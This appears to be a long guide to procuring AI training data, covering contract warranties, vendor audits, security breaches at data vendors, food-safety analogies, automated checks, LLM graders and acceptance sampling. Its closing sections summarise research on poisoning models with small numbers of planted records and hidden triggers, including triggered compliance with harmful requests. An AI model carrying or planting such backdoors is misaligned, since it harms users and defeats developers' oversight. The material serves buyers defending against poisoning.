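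A breach of any of the five warranties would usually leave evidence in the keystroke logs, the model provider's invoices or the payment records. The vendor holds nearly all of this evidence, so the developer needs a right to audit it. The contract should also provide that a record counts as machine-written if the vendor cannot produce the record's keystroke log within, say, ten business days. Otherwise a vendor that keeps poor logs would be harder to sue than one that keeps good ones.

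### Why "no hidden traits" is a poor warranty

A vendor has no way to check before signing that its data will not pass on any hidden trait, though a developer might prefer that simpler promise. Such traits pass mainly between models that share a base model, so the same 20,000 records could be harmless to one customer and harmful to another. The vendor may not know which model the developer will train.

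The developer can't confirm the promise either, because it can test only for traits it has thought of. If it found one, it would still have to show that the trait came from these records and not from the base model or other training data.

A warranty that the data contains no hidden traits could be worth having even if nobody can verify it in advance, because the vendor would bear the risk if one were later found. But that risk is hard to price. Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down, while nobody has comparable figures for hidden traits in purchased data. A careful vendor will therefore refuse to sign or charge heavily. A vendor that signs readily may not have understood the promise or may not expect to still be in business to honour it.

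The second process warranty promises less but is more useful. It gives the developer the facts it needs to choose its tests, and a claim it can prove if the vendor used a different model, though it does not guarantee that the named model has no bad traits. The parties can add a narrow promise about results, under which the vendor will replace the drafts if an agreed test shows that they cause a named behaviour. In the running purchase, that promise would cover at most $200,000 worth of records.

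### Time limits, notice and held-back payment

A warranty against hidden defects needs a time limit that runs from discovery. In the example purchase, the developer could ask for the right to bring a claim within twelve months of discovering a breach, and no later than four years after delivery. The second limit keeps the clause compliant with the Code if a court decides that the data is goods. The contract should also state that each warranty survives acceptance and payment. Vendors will want a shorter period, and two years would be a fair compromise for the freelancers' records, since most authorship checks happen early.

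The indemnity should last longer than the warranties. A copyright owner may not notice for years that a work was copied, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an owner who sues in time can recover damages for older infringements too. The simplest solution is to let the indemnity run for as long as a third party can bring a claim.

The vendor learns of many defects before the buyer does, for example when it dismisses a freelancer for pasting in chatbot answers on another customer's project. Anthropic requires contractors to report security incidents within 48 hours, but that duty covers unauthorised access to information, not bad data. A data contract should require the vendor to report any fact that makes a warranty doubtful within, say, five business days, and to identify the affected records. It should also require the vendor to preserve its logs, trace other records by the same worker,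 and help answer claims from third parties. The vendor can do this without naming its other customers.

The developer should also report defects promptly, stop using records it knows to be faulty, and give the vendor a chance to replace them. Otherwise, a court may reduce the developer's damages or, under the Code, reject the claim altogether.

Holding back part of the price gives the developer a remedy without a lawsuit. The developer could hold back 10%, or $50,000, for a year after the last delivery and deduct the cost of any breach. Holding back 20% would withhold $100,000 of the roughly $167,000 the vendor has left after paying its workers, and a small firm might then pay them late, which could delay the transfer of their rights. Putting the withheld money in escrow would reassure a vendor that fears the developer will invent defects to keep it.

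The contract has to explicitly permit the buyer to withhold payment or deduct claims from the vendor's fees. Scale's terms forbid customers to deduct claims from fees, and Appen's forbid them to withhold payment at all. Google, as a buyer, may deduct what a contractor owes it from any payment it owes the contractor, even under a different contract.

### Insurance and vendors that cannot pay

An indemnity is worth only what the vendor and its insurers can pay. Anthropic and Google both require general liability, workers' compensation and umbrella policies with limits of at least $1 million. General liability policies mainly cover injuries, damage to physical property and a few wrongs such as libel, so they would probably pay little or nothing towards the $4 million loss. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI claims from these policies.

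Professional liability insurance, which covers losses from faulty work, is the more relevant kind. Google requires $1 million of it for consulting, design or development services, and separate cover for privacy and network security if the contractor handles Google's data. Anthropic leaves any further cover to the individual order. A data buyer should ask for both kinds, and read the policy as well as the certificate. Many policies exclude copyright claims, refunds of fees, deliberate wrongdoing, or liability that the vendor took on only by contract. Most cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the vendor must keep renewing it as long as its warranties last.

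If the vendor goes bankrupt, a developer with an unpaid claim usually has to wait with the other unsecured creditors and may recover only a small part of what it is owed. The developer may also have to return any refund that the vendor paid in the 90 days before its bankruptcy. Money that the developer hasn't yet paid the vendor is safer, because the developer can usually deduct its losses under the same contract from what it still owes. Some vendors have a richer parent company that could guarantee their promises. A subcontractor can also give its warranties directly to the developer, so that they still hold if the vendor fails.

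Suppose the vendor in the running example has $300,000 in assets that creditors could reach and a professional policy with a $1 million limit. Counting the $50,000 it held back, the developer could recover at most $1.35 million, even if the insurer pays in full and no other creditor has a claim. Uncapped liability would not increase that amount, so the developer would do better to accept a cap near it and use its bargaining power to get the process warranties, the notice duty and the right to see the logs. It should also test each batch before using it in a product, because it would bear at least $2.65 million of a $4 million loss.

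## Auditing the vendor, and what food buyers learned

A buyer's right to see the vendor's logs depends on the exact wording of the contract, and a clause's heading can mislead. Anthropic's published purchasing terms have a clause headed "Records and Audit Rights", which requires the contractor to keep complete and accurate records. The clause lets Anthropic examine the "Deliverables", meaning the work it has bought, at any time, but does not let it examine the records.

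Another clause requires the contractor to make reasonable, good-faith efforts to comply with Anthropic's due diligence, including requests for information. A vendor might hand over its logs under this clause, but it could also argue for months about which efforts are reasonable.

The same terms require the contractor to log who read, changed or deleted protected information, and to keep the logs for at least 90 days. These security logs can show which account saved a record and when, but not whether the person using it wrote the text. Ninety days is also short. Freelancers finished the first batch of the running purchase on 23 October 2026, so a vendor that did the minimum could delete the last of its access logs for that work on 21 January 2027. In the $4 million example, the developer discovered the chatbot text eight months after the final delivery. Anthropic can ask for more in an individual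 order, and may well do so for large data purchases.

### What an audit right should cover

The contract for the running purchase could give the developer, or an auditor it appoints, access to:

- the logs of how each record came about, meaning keystrokes for the freelancers' text, and prompts, settings and unedited drafts for the model's
- the workers' contracts, qualification tests and payments, under pseudonyms, and the contracts with subcontractors
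- quality-control results, including every rejected record and the reason for rejecting it
- access logs for the systems that hold the data, with a history of who changed or exported what

Buyers tend to overlook the vendor's rejected records because they never receive them. But if editors have caught a freelancer submitting chatbot text ten times, they have probably missed some too. The rejected records might also have settled the dispute over Scale's work for Google.

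An inspector can visit a peanut factory unannounced, but the 36 freelancers who wrote for the first batch work at home, and the vendor's office may contain little besides desks. The auditor can instead name 50 records at noon, without warning, and require the vendor to produce their logs by the end of the next working day. If the developer already holds the hash of each day's log, the vendor cannot convincingly forge a log after the request. With the vendor's written consent, the developer can also have a few testers sign up as freelancers, paste in chatbot answers and see whether anybody notices. The testers' records must then stay out of the delivery.

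The vendor's contract with each subcontractor has to grant the same rights, because the developer has no contract with the subcontractor. This arrangement usually fails with the model provider. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* warns buyers of AI products that their audit rights often do not extend to the suppliers of the underlying models. The law firm suggests asking the main contractor to make good-faith efforts to enforce its own audit rights, or to pass on any reports and attestations the provider makes available. For the 20,000 machine drafts, the vendor's request logs and invoices would be more useful than either.

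Five years is a sensible period for keeping records because the developer has four years to bring a claim. But it is a long time to store people's keystrokes, and the privacy complaints against Scale show that European regulators may take an interest. The parties could agree to keep the raw keystrokes for two years and then only a summary for each record, such as the time spent writing and the share of text that was pasted.

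Vendors have reasonable objections to audits. An auditor with access to the platform might see other customers' projects, and answering questions takes staff away from producing data. An outside auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can address the first concern. To address the second, the contract can limit the developer to one full audit a year, plus one whenever it has evidence of a breach, and require the developer to pay unless the audit finds a serious fault. A vendor with a hundred small customers could still face a hundred audits, so small customers would do better to share one auditor and split the bill.

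### Security failures at Mercor and Scale

Mercor's troubles in 2026 began two suppliers away, with a security scanner called Trivy that LiteLLM's developers used. LiteLLM is free software that connects applications to AI models. Attackers compromised Trivy and used it to get into LiteLLM's release system. On 24 March they published two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. The bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechInformed. LiteLLM's developers said they had made the damage worse by using a shared build environment, leaving release credentials unchanged, and not specifying which version of Trivy to use.

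The intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the affected experts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. A lawsuit alleges that about three of those terabytes were interview recordings and identity documents, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a claims page from the law firm Hausfeld.

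Mercor (2026) said in its own summary of the investigation that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. That is compatible with the theft of terabytes of video. By Nolan's rule of thumb, a terabyte holds 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes hold 3,000 hours. If each interview lasts 20 minutes, that is 9,000 people, or about 0.2% of the network.

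Mercor also said that the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Meta nevertheless ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs", presumably excluding Meta, had increased their work with it. By November investors valued the company at twice what it was worth before the breach, which suggests that buyers can't count on the market to punish insecure vendors.

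An audit in February could have shown how well Mercor would cope if a component was compromised, even though the malware did not exist until March. The auditor could have asked whether Mercor's systems installed new versions of outside software on the day of release, how long access keys stayed valid, and why and for how long the company kept interview videos. Mercor's list of later measures includes auditing all third-party components, regularly changing credentials, tightening network controls and monitoring its systems around the clock. The list does not prove that Mercor lacked these measures, since a company can announce a stricter version of something it already did, but buyers can use it to question the next vendor.

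The published accounts describe theft, and none reports that the intruder altered training data. But an intruder who can copy a batch may also be able to change it, and the developer would need the daily hashes to detect the change. Mercor's letter to the experts is dated 93 days after the intruder got in. By then, a vendor that deleted its access logs after 90 days, and had not set any aside for investigators, would have lost the entries from the first days of the attack.

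Scale's lapse was much easier to find. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that the company kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anybody with the link could open, and in some cases edit. The reporters looked at 85 documents, thousands of pages in all. Some were marked confidential, and some listed workers' private email addresses. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. An auditor could have found the problem in five minutes by opening a few links in a logged-out browser. The lapse mattered for quality as well as secrecy, because an outsider who could edit the instructions could have changed what the workers wrote.

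### What a security certificate covers

A vendor that would rather not host an audit often offers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate instead. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a company's controls under criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The criteria cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies a company after checking that the company identifies its security risks, chooses measures against them and keeps reviewing both.

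Neither examination includes reading the data. A vendor whose freelancers took every answer from a chatbot could pass both if it stored the answers securely. A SOC 2 report that covers "processing integrity", meaning whether a system handles its input completely and accurately, is some evidence that the vendor's export contains what the freelancers submitted, but not that the submissions are good. The buyer should read the scope of either document, because a company can leave out the platform the freelancers work on. It should also read the exceptions, which are the tests that the controls failed.

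LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification at the time of the attack. According to TechInformed, a compliance start-up called Delve had reportedly handled the earlier certification work. Days before the attack, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) had accused the start-up, in *Delve*, of inventing evidence and drafting conclusions for auditors who "rubber stamp reports". Delve denied this and said that independent auditors issue all final reports. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, then announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek a new certification with another firm and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced an updated report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

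Whether or not the accusation is true, a buyer cannot tell from a logo on a website whether a SOC 2 examination was careful. Even an honest examination might have missed the compromised scanner, though a competent examiner would usually ask about release credentials that never change.

Newer certificates do not fill the gap. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced one in October for AI systems and agents, not datasets. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of those systems and agents.

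The certificates are still worth having, because the developer then doesn't have to examine passwords and backups itself and its auditor can focus on how people write the records. Food companies have been working on a similar division of labour for more than sixty years.

### Controlling the work instead of testing the result

Around 1960 the American food company Pillsbury was developing meals for astronauts, who could not be allowed to fall ill in orbit. Working with NASA and the US Army's laboratories, the company looked for the steps in production where a hazard could get in or be removed, and controlled those steps. It could not rely on testing the finished food, because testing destroys the food and Pillsbury would have had to test most of each batch to be confident enough in the rest.

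The method became known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. The producer lists the hazards and finds the critical control points, which are the steps where it can prevent or remove those hazards. For each point, it sets a limit, measures whether the process stays within it, and decides in advance what to do if it doesn't. The producer also keeps records and checks that the system works. In pasteurising milk, the usual limit is 72°C for 15 seconds. An instrument records the temperature throughout, and a valve sends the milk back to be reheated if the temperature drops. An inspector can learn more from the temperature record than from tasting the milk.

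A data vendor can work in the same way. For the running purchase, the control points might be:

| Step | Hazard | Limit | If the work misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | One person runs several accounts | One verified identity per account | Close the extra accounts and review their records |
| Writing | A freelancer pastes in chatbot text | No pasted passage longer than 20 words | An editor examines the record and its keystroke log |
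| Drafting | The vendor's software calls a different model | Every request names the model in the contract | Draft the record again |
| Export | Somebody adds or alters records | Every record's hash matches a logged submission or edit | Hold the whole batch |

The table is weakest in its third column, which sets the limits. Nobody has measured how much chatbot text a 20-word limit on pasting keeps out, and a freelancer can get round it by typing the text instead. Heating to 72°C for 15 seconds, by comparison, has a known effect, because microbiologists have measured how quickly heat kills bacteria. The limits for drafting and export are firmer than the pasting limit, because software can check them exactly.

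### Matching the check to the hazard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies similar reasoning to imports. Its Foreign Supplier Verification Program took effect in January 2016, according to the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Foreign Supplier Verification Programs*, and makes the importer responsible for checking the foreign producer. The importer identifies the food's hazards, reviews the supplier's record, and chooses checks based on both. LegalFix's copy of the rule, *Section 1.506*, lists site audits, sampling and testing, a review of the supplier's safety records, and other suitable measures.

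If a supplier controls a hazard that could kill or seriously injure people, the default is a yearly site audit by a qualified auditor, as Registrar Corp's *Supplier Verification Activities to Help You Stay Compliant* explains. An importer that prefers another method must explain in writing why it would be as safe. For milder hazards, test results or records may be enough. American food factories have a parallel rule. eCFR's *Conducting supplier verification activities for raw materials and other ingredients* generally requires them to check a supplier before first using an ingredient and periodically afterwards. If they check by site audit, the auditor must review the supplier's written safety plan, under eCFR's *Onsite audit*.

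Many importers had no verification program at all. Food Safety Tech's *Failure to Have Foreign Supplier Verification Plan a Common Inspection Observation* reported that this was the most common fault in FDA inspections under the rule and had drawn 552 citations since the 2017 fiscal year. Other importers had no written analysis of the hazards.

A developer can apply the same principle voluntarily. Price is a bad measure of how closely to check a dataset. A few thousand dollars' worth of examples that teach a model when to refuse a dangerous request, or how to use a customer's bank account, should get a full audit with log tracing. A much larger order for product descriptions might need only a review of the vendor's records. The purchase in the running example falls between the two. It is general writing, but the developer sells a chatbot to the public, and the vendor at first did not name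 the model that produced two-fifths of the first batch.

The principle works less well for data because the developer has to guess how severe a hazard is. An importer knows roughly what *Salmonella* does to a child, but a developer buying answers about cookery may not foresee that they will change how its model behaves in some other subject. When in doubt, the developer should treat the hazard as serious, although this will sometimes waste money.

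### Melamine and a test that cheats understood

In 2008 Chinese dairies bought much of their milk from small farms through collection stations. The dairies paid according to protein content, which discouraged sellers from adding water. The standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, which protein contains, and multiplying the result by 6.38.

Melamine is an industrial chemical used in plastics. It contains no protein, but two-thirds of its weight is nitrogen, so one gram registers in the test as about 4.25 grams of protein. Suppose a trader has a kilogram of milk with 32 grams of protein and adds 250 grams of water. The protein content falls to 25.6 grams per kilogram, below the Chinese minimum of 29.5. Adding one gram of melamine per kilogram raises the reading to almost 30, and the trader has a quarter more milk to sell.

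Melamine can form stones in the kidneys, and infants who drank little besides formula got the highest doses. About 294,000 children fell ill, more than 50,000 went to hospital, and the authorities attributed six deaths to the formula. When the government tested infant formula from 109 companies, it found melamine in products from 22 of them. The largest offender, Sanlu, had an official exemption from quality inspections.

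The trick was already known. In 2007 American investigators had found melamine in Chinese wheat gluten after it killed cats and dogs across the United States. The melamine had been added for the same purpose, and laboratories could test for it. A year later, the dairies were still paying for milk by its nitrogen content.

The FDA later wrote this kind of fraud into its import rules. Its revised proposal, *Foreign Supplier Verification Programs for Importers of Food for Humans and Animals*, expanded the hazards an importer must consider to include those introduced deliberately for economic gain.

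Several tests that data buyers use can be passed by data that lacks the quality they want, just as a nitrogen test for protein can be passed by food that lacks protein. High agreement between annotators doesn't show that people did the work, because language models' answers match people's very closely. A passing score from a well-known AI-text detector doesn't show it either, since a freelancer can run the same detector and reword an answer until it passes. If the vendor pays its workers according to either measure, they have a reason to learn how the test works.

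One remedy is to measure something closer to what the buyer wants. Chemists can separate the protein from the milk before measuring its nitrogen, which leaves the melamine behind. The closest equivalent for authorship is to watch freelancers do some of the writing, for example in a supervised session on a topic they learn only at the start. Another remedy is to change the tests often and keep some of them secret. Secrecy is fair as long as the rule against chatbots is public, because honest freelancers can follow it without knowing how the developer checks for violations.

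Dishonest suppliers eventually find a way around any test. After Chinese inspectors began looking for melamine, they found a dairy that was adding protein extracted from scraps of leather, which a melamine test does not detect.

### Peanut Corporation of America and the auditor it paid

Food buyers also rely on certificates of analysis. A certificate lists the laboratory results for one lot of goods, such as "*Salmonella*: negative", so that the buyer does not have to repeat every test. It is useful only if the sample came from that lot and the supplier passes on the result unchanged. A data vendor's accuracy report on a batch is a similar document.

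Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and paste to hundreds of food companies. In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* from its products sickened at least 714 people in 46 American states, nine of whom died. More than 360 companies recalled over 3,900 products. The company's own tests had found *Salmonella* a dozen times in 2007 and 2008. It shipped some lots before the results came back, and others with certificates based on samples from different lots. In 2015 a court sentenced its former owner, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

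Buyers had asked for audits. In 2008, a private firm rated Peanut Corporation's plant in Georgia "superior". Peanut Corporation had hired and paid the firm and knew when its auditor would come. According to The New York Times, the auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could readily carry *Salmonella*. Kellogg accepted such audits and estimated its losses from the recall at around $70 million. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the Georgia plant in 2002 and to a sister plant in Texas in 2006, where they found dozens of dead mice. Nestlé rejected both plants.

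One pair of companies is weak evidence, but economists have tested the point in a randomized experiment. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

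The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much depended on who paid the auditor. That hardly matters to a data buyer, who can copy most of those changes together. The developer should choose the auditor, get the report directly and have someone else recheck a few findings. Even if the vendor pays, the fee should not depend on the result. The FDA's import rule forbids fees that depend on the result and conflicts of interest that influence it, but allows the supplier to pay. It also lets importers rely on the supplier's own laboratory tests, an arrangement that Peanut Corporation abused.

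An auditor paid by the buyer is biased too, because every fault it finds is a reason to pay the vendor less. The vendor should see the findings and have a week or two to answer them. The auditor also needs to know the data trade. Someone who has only examined password policies will miss a freelancer who submits polished legal answers every two minutes, much as the produce expert missed *Salmonella*.

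### Why food is the easier case

Most food hazards are already known. A peanut processor worries about *Salmonella*, mould toxins, metal fragments and a few other things, all of which a laboratory can measure. Even melamine was easy to find once somebody looked for it. A developer has no comparable list of the dispositions a model might acquire.

Contaminated peanut butter also harms whoever eats it, so one customer's bad result is a warning to all the others. With data, the harm can depend on which model the buyer trains, so a buyer can conclude little even if a vendor truthfully reports that ten earlier customers had no complaints.

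When people fell ill in 2008, hospitals reported the cases. Public laboratories compared the bacteria's genetic fingerprints and found that patients in many states had caught the same strain, which investigators traced to one company's peanut butter within a few months. No public body collects reports of odd behaviour in AI models and traces it to purchased data, so a developer has to trace it alone, with whatever logs its vendors have kept.

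### An audit of the running vendor

Before the second batch, the developer sends two auditors to the vendor for three days, which costs $15,000, or 3% of the order. (All figures are illustrative.) The auditors first trace 60 of the 3,600 records from the vendor's own freelancers back to the keystroke log, the worker's contract and the payment. They then trace each submission forward from the log to the delivery to see what became of it. The daily logs match the hashes the developer received in October.

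The rejected records are more informative than the sample. Editors rejected 500 submissions from these freelancers, 170 of them as suspected chatbot text. Three people submitted 120 of those 170. The vendor had not noticed because each editor saw one record at a time and nobody added up the rejections by worker. The same three people have 260 accepted records in the batch.

The keystroke logs show that 150 of the 260 were each entered in a single paste. The vendor replaces all 260, closes the three accounts and agrees to count rejections by worker every week. The auditors find nothing wrong with the other 33 freelancers. But someone who reads a chatbot's answer off a phone and types it in leaves a fairly ordinary keystroke log, so the audit may have caught only the freelancers who didn't bother to retype.

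## Inspecting a delivery

The second batch in the running example, whose figures are all illustrative, contains 10,000 records. Sixty freelancers wrote 6,000 of them, 100 each, on the vendor's platform. A model with a permissive licence drafted the other 4,000, and people edited the drafts. The audit gave the developer a fair idea of how the vendor works, but the developer still has to judge the text itself. One person spending three minutes on each record would need 500 hours to read the batch, so software checks all 10,000 records and people read a sample.

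### What software can check

A program can run the checks that have a definite answer. It can confirm that every record's hash matches the signed manifest, that no field is empty, that no response stops mid-sentence and that the text contains no invisible characters. It can also find exact duplicates, which have identical hashes. These checks are almost never wrong. If they find obvious defects, such as 200 empty responses, the vendor probably did not inspect the data before shipping it.

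To find near-duplicates, a program measures what share of their word sequences two records have in common, and the buyer decides how much is too much. A batch of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare. A limit of 80% will catch an answer that a freelancer resubmitted with three words changed, but it will also flag some short, legitimate answers that are naturally similar. The buyer should include earlier batches in the comparison. Otherwise it could pay $10 twice for the same record and end up with a model that recites the repeated text. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

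The developer also compares the batch with the tests it will use to score the model, because training on test questions inflates the score. The usual check looks for long identical strings of words, so it misses reworded questions. In 2023 Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on rephrased test questions. Its scores on those tests rivalled GPT-4's, and the usual check found no overlap. Searching by meaning and having a language model compare the closest pairs works better, as does keeping some test questions that are never shared outside the company.

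Searches for copied text have the same weakness, and they cover only the sources the buyer can search. A program would find a paragraph copied from a public website but would probably miss the reworded repair manuals in the $4 million example.

Some personal data is easy for a program to find. Email addresses have a recognisable format. Payment card numbers end in a check digit that a random number matches one time in ten, so a program can rule out most order numbers that look like card numbers. Names are harder to find, and a phrase like "the only dentist in the village" identifies someone without naming them. A buyer can measure how much its program misses by adding 100 complaints from invented customers to a copy of the batch and counting how many the program finds.

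For rankings and labels, software can train a small model on part of the data, then flag labels in the rest to which the model assigns a low probability. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller tested this method in 2021 on ten well-known test sets. When people checked the flagged labels, about 51% were wrong. That is a high rate when perhaps one label in thirty is wrong overall, but a buyer that deleted every flagged record would discard about as many good records as bad ones.

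The last check is a search for odd words and clusters, such as a phrase that is rare in ordinary text but turns up in 40 records from one account. The cause may be a freelancer's habit, a badly worded instruction or a poisoned record. The search is a weak defence against poisoning. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tried several filters on fine-tuning data that contained records planted to make a model leak other people's prompts. The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. The score combines the share of poisoned records that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A filter that did equally well on both would catch 38 of 100 poisoned records and raise 62 false alarms. Reese and colleagues add that the trigger for a planted behaviour can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation,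 which leaves no odd word or phrase to find.

False alarms add up when a buyer runs many checks. Eight checks that each wrongly flag 1% of records, independently of one another, would flag about 770 records in a faultless batch of 10,000. Reviewing them all would take almost 40 hours. It is better to set strict limits on what most checks flag and reserve the sensitive settings for the defects that would do the most damage.

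### Letting a model grade the batch

A language model can also grade all 10,000 records against the written instructions, probably for a few hundred dollars at most. Its grades are most useful for choosing which records people should read first. Using them to accept or reject a batch is riskier, because a model that misgrades a certain kind of answer will do so every time, and grading more records won't correct the error.

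*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that a small grader bias can reverse a comparison. In its example, 63% of the answers in one group are good, and 65% in the other. The grader passes 90% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. If it passes only 87% of the good answers in the second group, that group's pass rate is 58.3% and the first group's is 58.55%, so the better group looks slightly worse. The paper compares two versions of an AI system, but the arithmetic is the same for freelancers' answers and machine drafts. There is reason to expect such a bias here, because Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. The developer should therefore not let the drafting model grade its own 4,000 records.

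Buyers have to check the grader before relying on it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that answering any question about the grader itself requires either gold labels, which are verdicts the buyer trusts, or a test with differently worded instructions. Statistics on how consistent the grades are cannot answer these questions, because they depend partly on which records were graded.

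For the second batch, the developer could draw 300 records at random from the freelancers' part and 300 from the drafts. Two people who know the subject would judge each record without seeing the grader's verdict, then settle their differences. For each part, the developer would then count how many bad records the grader flagged and how many good ones it flagged by mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both rates with confidence intervals, and says that anyone who applies one set of rates to several models must justify doing so. The same caution makes sense when applying one set of rates to several groups of writers.

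Random draws will turn up few bad records if the batch is decent. The vendor's log of rejected submissions can supply more, but testing the grader on those will probably overstate its accuracy, because they were bad enough for an editor to notice.

### How many records people should read

Suppose a share p of the records is bad, and somebody reads n records chosen at random. Each is good with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad record, the reader needs an n that brings this down to 5%:

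n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small.

If 1% of the records are defective, the reader needs a random sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record. If 0.5% are defective, or 250 in an order of 50,000, the reader needs about 600, which take 30 hours to read.

For ten bad records in 50,000, the formula gives about 15,000, which is too many because it assumes that the reader might draw the same record twice. Each of the ten has a chance of n ÷ 50,000 of being in a sample of n records, so the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − n ÷ 50,000)^10, which falls to 5% when n is about 12,900. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that the simpler formula is good enough while the sample is less than a tenth of the total.

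Seeing one bad record is seldom a reason to reject 10,000, so a buyer also needs to decide how many to tolerate. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, in which the buyer inspects a random part of a delivery and takes or refuses the whole. The buyer chooses a defect rate that it is happy with, a rate that it will not put up with, and the risk it accepts of getting each case wrong. With X for the number of defects in the sample and c for the most it will accept, the plan has to satisfy two conditions:

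- P(X ≤ c) is at least 1 − α when the batch has the good rate, where α is the risk of refusing a good batch.
- P(X ≤ c) is at most β when the batch has the bad rate, where β is the risk of taking a bad one.

A computer tries c = 0, 1, 2 and so on until some sample size satisfies both. For rates of 1% and 5% and risks of 5% each, the smallest plan is to read 181 records and accept up to four defects. Klie and colleagues found that plans of this kind can need up to 50% fewer records than estimating the error rate with comparable guarantees. Splitting the sample in two lowers the average number further, because nobody has to read the second half if the first is clearly good or clearly bad.

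Few people who make datasets run checks like this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports that only 18% of the publications it examined that used human annotation gave an error rate. The median rate was 6%, and the median sample was 200 records. With a sample of that size, the true rate behind an observed 6% could easily be 3% or 9%.

### The standard plan

Manufacturers have used printed tables for this since the Second World War. The current international standard is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), came out in January. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces its origins to an American military standard. ISO 2859-1 covers "data or records" as well as goods.

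The buyer uses the batch size and an acceptance quality limit (AQL) to look up how many items to sample and how many defects to allow. The AQL is the worst average defect rate that the buyer considers satisfactory over a series of batches. QCADVISOR's *AQL* (2023) and *AQL calculation tables* both reproduce the row for batches of 3,201 to 10,000 items, which sets a sample of 200 at the normal level of inspection. With an AQL of 1%, the buyer accepts the batch if the sample contains five defects or fewer and otherwise refuses it.

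The chart shows how often this plan accepts a batch, depending on the true defect rate.

```
Defect rate   Chance of acceptance
0.5%          ████████████████████  99.9%
1%            ████████████████████  98%
2%            ████████████████      79%
3%            █████████             45%
4%            ████                  19%
5%            █                      7%
6%            ▌                      2%
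```

(The figures use the Poisson approximation on which the military tables relied. The exact chance at 5% is closer to 6%.)

An AQL of 1% mainly protects the vendor. A batch with 2% defects, twice the agreed rate, still passes about four times in five. The buyer's protection comes from inspecting several batches. If a vendor's batches always have 3% defects, a single batch will pass almost half the time, but five in a row will all pass less than 2% of the time.

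The limit also has to be realistic. A dataset with the median published error rate of 6% would almost never pass at an AQL of 1%. At 4%, where the table allows 14 defects in a sample of 200, it would pass about 77% of the time. If a buyer insists on 1% for a dataset priced at $10 a record, the vendor may raise the price or dispute what counts as a defect.

ISO intends the tables for batches from one producer and one production process, and applies them separately to each process when there are several. Freelancers wrote one part of the second batch and a model drafted the other. Each part has between 3,201 and 10,000 records, so the developer needs a sample of 200 from each. A single sample of 200 from the whole batch would contain only about 80 of the model's drafts, and good work by the freelancers could hide a serious fault in the drafts.

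### A fixed number of poisoned records

Tolerating five defects in 200 makes sense for ordinary mistakes, because their harm is roughly proportional to their number. A model trained on 9,900 sound answers and 100 careless ones will be a little worse. The same tolerance is unsuitable for poisoned records, which reinforce one another, and a small number of them can be enough to compromise a model regardless of the dataset's size.

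The best evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included in the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

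The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. It varied the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 records, and the number of poisoned records still mattered far more than their share of the data. The models behaved normally without the trigger.

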